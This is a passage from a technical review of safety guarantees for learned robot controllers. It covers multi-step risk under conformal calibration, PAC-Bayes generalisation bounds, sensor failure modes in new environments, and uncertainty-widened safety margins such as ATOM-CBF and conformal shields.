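However, a run has many steps. If the limit is 1% per step and the run has 100 steps, then without further assumptions the probability of at least one failure is bounded only by the sum, 100 × 1% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the steps were independent, the bound would still be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the maze, the limit was 2% and a run could have 60 actions, so the sum is 120%.

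The sum is pessimistic because most proposed actions are not hazards. In the recorded data, 16.8% of them were hazards. If the same share applied at every step, the risk per step would be at most 0.02 × 0.168, or about 0.34%, and the sum over 60 actions would be about 20%. But nobody has shown that this share holds for the planner's actions.

A stricter limit requires more calibration data and makes the filter refuse more actions. To keep the sum of the per-step limits over 60 actions below 5%, each limit has to be about 0.08%, which requires at least 1,199 recorded hazards. Mootz and colleagues had 598. At a limit of 0.2%, the filter with the safety encoder already refused 28% of safe actions, and the filter that used the planner's latent refused 67%.

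The first step may also fail, because the calibration hazards came from random actions, whereas the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal, so the new hazards need not be exchangeable with the old ones. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work. The low contact rates in the maze are therefore measured results that do not follow from the theorem.

Calibrating on whole runs, as in the rice experiment, avoids having to add up the risk from each step. The 12% limit applies to a complete pour, but it required 50 recorded spills by the same controller. Collecting that many failures is practical with rice but less so with cars. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead keeps adjusting the threshold while the system runs. According to Mootz and colleagues, this bounds a long-run average, but not the risk in any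 particular run.

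## What generalisation to new environments requires

Most robots also work in places where their designers collected no data. A new place can have a different layout or look different, or the robot can move or sense differently there. Each of these changes violates a different premise of a safety proof.

A new layout puts walls and obstacles in different positions. This invalidates any barrier function that has the old positions built in and makes a camera model of one particular scene useless. The robot's dynamics model and vision module may still be as accurate as before.

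A change in the environment's appearance changes e in o = g(x, e) but leaves the state and its dynamics the same. Rain, dusk or a patterned carpet can push the perception error past its assumed maximum, and the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. In the driving tests described earlier, fog and rain made the vision-based car unsafe on roads where it was safe in clear weather.

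New dynamics, such as those caused by worn brakes, change f, so the barrier inequality can fail even if every estimate is exact. A changed sensor alters g. For example, a heavy load might lower a car's camera from 1 m above the road to 90 cm. A vision module that judges distance by where the vehicle ahead meets the road in the image will then report about 33 m when the true gap is 30 m, and h will be more than 3 m too high.

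### Carrying a scan-based certificate to a new layout

LOCUS, the lidar controller with a barrier function on scans, was safe in rooms it had never seen. The argument that such a certificate carries over has three premises:

- Whether the robot is safe depends only on what it senses nearby.
- The scans in a new room resemble those in training, because most rooms consist of the same walls, corners and gaps in a different order.
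- The robot moves the same way everywhere. Dawson and colleagues assume that the action alone approximately determines how far the robot moves and turns, if it has no estimate of its state.

If all three conditions hold, the inequality that held for a scan and the next one in training also holds in the new room, and the usual induction proves safety.

Thin obstacles violate the premise about sensing. With the 32 beams LOCUS used, a chair leg 5 cm wide can fall between beams until the robot is 25 cm away. The scanner on the LOCUS robot can provide one beam per degree, and at that spacing a beam would always hit the leg from 2.9 m or closer.

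Glass is harder because more beams don't help. If the laser passes through a glass door and hits a wall 3 m behind it, the scan looks like that of an open doorway. h is then wrong, even though the scan is entirely familiar and the robot moves as expected.

Stationary hidden obstacles matter less for a robot that can stop at once, as explained earlier, but only if the obstacles are at the height of the scan. A flat scan misses a tabletop above the scanner or a hole in the floor. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, had to tilt a simulated robot's lidar 17° downwards so it could measure the bottom of a shallow hole. Their robot then drove round the hole, while a robot with an earlier safety filter fell in.

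The premise about familiar scans can also fail. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a network to estimate an obstacle's distance and direction from simulated lidar scans of circular obstacles with a radius of at most half a metre. A small racing car with a standard safety filter avoided every such circle but hit 18% of obstacles when they were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. LOCUS has some protection against this because part of its barrier function is the shortest reading in the scan.

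### What 500 rooms without a collision show

LOCUS had no collisions in 500 random simulated rooms. By the 3/N rule, the collision probability is at most about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

The bound applies to a single room, and each trial lasted at most ten seconds. A robot that drove through 360 such rooms in an hour, with a 0.6% probability of collision in each, would have an 88% chance of at least one collision. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 per room would take about 30,000 rooms without a collision.

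The guarantee also applies only to rooms sampled in the same way as those used to compute it. Suppose one real room in 20 has a glass door and the robot always drives into it. The robot's collision rate in real rooms is then at least 5%, but testing it in simulated rooms without glass would not reveal this, however many rooms were used.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The calculation for LOCUS needs test rooms that were not used in training. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a bound from the training environments themselves. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied it to robots by treating each whole environment as one data point.

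The designer starts with a probability distribution P₀ over controllers, called the prior, which must not depend on the N training environments. Training then replaces it with a distribution P that favours the controllers that did well. In each new environment, the robot draws one controller at random from P and uses it throughout. Its cost is a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

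average cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √R,

where R = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N).

The divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution P from the prior P₀. For a finite set of controllers, it is the sum of P(i) ln(P(i)/P₀(i)) over the set. If the prior gives 148 controllers equal weight and training selects one, the divergence is ln 148, or about 5. If training spreads the weight evenly over the best ten, the divergence is about 2.7. The divergence is therefore smaller when the choice relies less on the training data.

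With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 5 and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 8.75, so R = 13.75/2,000 and √R is about 0.083. A controller distribution that collided in 5% of the training environments is then guaranteed to collide in at most 13.3% of new ones on average.

This square-root form is convenient for training but loose when the cost is low. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, use (√(C + R) + √R)² instead, where C is the average training cost. They prove that this bound is the tighter of the two whenever it is below 25%. Majumdar and colleagues compute their final figures from the inequality underlying the square-root form, which is tighter still but has to be solved numerically. For the example, the three bounds are:

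| Average training cost | Square-root form | Quadratic form | Numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

For comparison, 1,000 fresh test environments without a collision would give a bound of about 0.5% at the same confidence. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same environments for both training and the guarantee. Its bound also has no unknown constant, unlike the learning-theory bound for groups of robots discussed earlier.

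The bound places no conditions on switching between modes, because it uses a single cost for each whole run. Veer and Majumdar make use of this with a network that repeatedly uses sensor data to select a manoeuvre from a prepared library and then executes it for a while.

### Results on robots

In simulation, Majumdar and colleagues trained a wheeled vehicle with a depth sensor in 1,000 environments and obtained a guarantee that it would cross at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision. They also trained a simulated arm to grasp objects using a colour and depth camera, and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% with 2,000 training objects.

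They also trained controllers for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone, which relied on a simulated depth sensor, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This is consistent with the guarantee, but with so few trials the true success rate could be from about 68% to 99%.

Veer and Majumdar obtained guarantees of 75 to 80% for two simulated robots: a drone that used a colour and depth camera to fly among obstacles, and a four-legged robot that used vision to walk on rough ground. They first trained the prior on a separate set of environments, because an uninformed prior for a neural network can give a bound above 100%.

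These guarantees apply to the robot's actual runs, so they don't require assumptions about what information an encoder keeps. But they only hold on average across environments, so the robot could still fail every time in a particular building. A guarantee that allows failure in a fifth to a quarter of environments is much weaker than the safety certificates described in earlier sections.

### What counts as a new sample

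All these bounds assume that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and that the samples are independent. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, point out that robot data usually aren't independent, because each observation depends on the robot's previous movements. Ten thousand images from one office are therefore only one sample of offices. Wear, changing loads and changing terrain also shift the distribution over time.

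The same applies to conformal prediction. According to Yun and Azizan, *Perceive with Confidence* by Dixit and colleagues (2025) uses conformal prediction to put robust boxes around the obstacles a robot perceives. To guarantee such boxes in a new building, an engineer can calibrate on whole buildings. Suppose the engineer has 99 buildings and finds, for each one, the smallest enlargement with which every box contains its obstacle. If q is the 95th smallest of these values, a new building needs an enlargement greater than q with probability at most 5%, provided it is exchangeable with the other 99. Calibrating on images from one building would not support this claim, however many images there were.

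An average can hide frequent failures in rare conditions such as fog, so another approach is to verify each kind of situation separately. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) mention scenario-based work by Watson and colleagues (2025) on aircraft and small racing cars that use neural networks for vision. According to Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, such methods mostly work out what the verifier has to assume about perception, and do not provide coverage guarantees from a finite sample. Someone still has to show that the network meets the assumptions in each scenario, and the robot has to identify which scenario it is in.

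### When the new place is not drawn like the old

Sun and colleagues illustrate the limit of sampling with a game in which a learner has to find a hidden rectangle by testing points inside a fixed square. Testing more points locates the rectangle's edges inside the square more accurately, but even infinitely many points give no information about the part of the rectangle outside the square.

Majumdar and colleagues extend their theory to new environments from a different distribution, as long as its divergence from the training distribution is at most a known number B. The basic inequality is

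average cost in the new places ≤ B + average of e^(cost − 1) over the training distribution.

This bound is very loose for collisions. Even a controller that never fails, with a cost of 0 everywhere, gets a bound of at least e^(−1), or 0.37. If the robot moves to a type of building that made up half of the training distribution, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Simple arithmetic gives a tighter bound here, since the failure rate in half of the cases can be at most twice the overall rate.

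If the new places contain something absent from the training distribution, such as a glass door, the divergence is infinite. Yun and Azizan object that the robot would also need to know B in advance, and a robot entering an unfamiliar building cannot measure it.

Without such a bound, the robot can try to recognise unfamiliar inputs and respond to them. Some methods hand control to a fallback or steer back to familiar states. Others use barrier functions or reachability analysis to try to keep the robot in familiar states throughout. Yun and Azizan place the uncertainty-aware latent safety filters of Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) in this last group. This approach can work if the unfamiliar inputs come from a place the robot can avoid. It fails if fog comes down, because every direction then leads to unfamiliar images.

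### Margins that widen with unfamiliarity

ATOM-CBF is Yun and Azizan's answer to this problem. It uses the measurement-robust filter of Dean and colleagues but replaces the fixed error bound with one that grows when an input looks unfamiliar. A separate module gives each input a score U. On calibration data from the training distribution, the designer finds the largest ratio of actual error to score,

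φ = max |estimate − true value| / U,

separately for the obstacle's distance and direction. At run time, the filter multiplies φ by the current score and combines the two results into one error bound.

The scores came from one of two methods. The first trains an ensemble of five networks from different random starting weights and measures how much their outputs disagree. The second, SCOD, needs only one network. It stores a compressed record of how the network's fit to its training data depends on its weights, and gives a high score to an input that does not match this record.

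With SCOD, a typical familiar scan gave a margin of about 16 cm in distance and 4° in direction. Unfamiliar scans had scores about 2.5 times as high, which widened these margins to about 40 cm and 11°. The ensemble gave similar margins on familiar scans, but its scores were often at least ten times as high on unfamiliar ones, giving margins of at least 1.8 m and 55°.

The table gives the results for the simulated racing car with lidar and unfamiliar obstacles, over 1,000 runs per filter. The last two rows show how often the true value was within its margin.

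| | Standard filter | ATOM-CBF, SCOD | ATOM-CBF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance within margin | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Direction within margin | – | 54.4% | 99.99% |

The ensemble was better than SCOD at detecting unfamiliar scans. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar scan, it gave the familiar scan the higher score only 0.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% for SCOD. But its large scores made the car so cautious that it usually got stuck. A good detector can therefore still be a poor basis for a margin, which depends on the size of the error.

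The last two rows also show that the safety theorem does not explain the lack of collisions with SCOD. The theorem requires the true error to stay within the bound, but the distance was outside its margin almost four-fifths of the time. The combined bound that the filter uses is only about 11% wider than the distance margin, so it was probably too small most of the time too.

The task may have been easy. The barrier function requires the car not to point at the obstacle, and from far away this requirement depends little on the exact distance. The filter also received the true radius of the circle around each obstacle, which a robot in a new place would have to estimate.

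The calibration is less strict than a true worst-case bound, because Yun and Azizan discard data with unusual scores before they compute φ. They do this because a tiny score with an ordinary error makes the ratio very large. In the lidar test with SCOD, this removed about 15% of the 40,000 calibration points. With the outliers left in, the distance ratio more than doubled and the car reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs.

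Another test of ATOM-CBF used a simulated four-legged robot with a colour camera. The robot had trained on high-contrast scenes with a sphere as the obstacle, and the unfamiliar runs used a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. With a standard filter, the robot collided in 2 of 100 familiar runs and 97 of 100 unfamiliar ones. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it had no collisions in 100 unfamiliar runs. The controller was designed to steer towards the obstacle and there was no goal to reach, so a robot that stood still would also have passed. The test is good evidence that the detectors responded to the change in the images, but not that the robot could still do useful work.

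Neither detector would help with the glass door, because the scan looks like a scan of an open doorway. They would also miss worn brakes, which do not change the image. The car can detect worn brakes only by comparing how much it slowed down with how much it should have.

### Acting only on what every possible state allows

A vision module can also represent uncertainty by reporting a set of possible states. Scarbro and colleagues use such sets in a shield, a safety filter for systems with finitely many states. They divide a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. Conformal prediction turns the network's output for each image into a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

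Suppose the aircraft may be left of the centreline or on it. Going straight and turning right could be acceptable in both states, so the shield allows either action. If the possible states include both the far left and the far right, the first requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the shield allows no action.

An action is acceptable in a state if, with perfect perception and the best choices afterwards, the probability of failure within five steps is at most λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if an aircraft has perfect perception, follows the shield and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tried, this bound is 41% after five steps and 96% after 30, so it soon stops being useful.

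For the tests, the researchers collected 5,500 colour images from a simulated TurtleBot that stood in for the aircraft. They measured how often the network returned each set of states and used a model checker to calculate the probability of each outcome over up to 30 steps. Requiring the sets to contain the true state more often generally reduced failures but made the aircraft get stuck more often. When the sets had to contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield in some settings. At 99% and 99.5%, it completed fewer runs because it was very likely to get stuck.

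The 95% figure does not carry over to a moving aircraft, even on the same taxiway, because the calibration images came from random positions, while the shield's actions determine which positions the aircraft visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting data with the shield running and recalibrating on it, but leave this and a safety bound for imperfect perception to future work. On a new taxiway, the sets may grow if the network's outputs are uncertain, but if it assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, they stay small and leave out the true state.

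### Default caution for unknown objects

Even a robot that detects an obstacle correctly may not know how dangerous it is. Zheng and colleagues use a colour camera and lidar to score each object for four hazards: its motion, its potential to fall, its sharpness and its heat. Each score r is between 0 and 1, and the four combine as

φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

A higher φ makes the safety filter push the robot away from the object more strongly. If the sensors provide no usable evidence about a hazard, its score defaults to 0.25. Low confidence also raises any score below 0.25 towards that value, but never lowers a higher one. An object with no usable evidence for any hazard therefore gets φ = 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. In a test on 100 pictures, sharp objects averaged 0.71 and blunt ones 0.58, so the robot treats an unknown object almost like a sharp one.

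This default is sensible for an object that the robot has detected. An object that lidar detects but the camera cannot match stays on the map as an ordinary obstacle. But an object that neither sensor detects gets no score, so the default does not protect against missed detections.

The scores can also change little despite real differences in danger. When the robot's requested speed past a fixed obstacle rose from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s, the average φ rose only from 0.449 to 0.463, although the robot's kinetic energy would be 16 times higher if it reached the requested speeds.

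Zheng and colleagues tested navigation only in simulation, with demonstrations such as delivering a meal in a restaurant. Some of the perception was specific to that setting. For example, the program detected steam from a pot by comparing the camera image with a reference image of the same scene without steam. A robot in an unfamiliar building would not have such a reference image.
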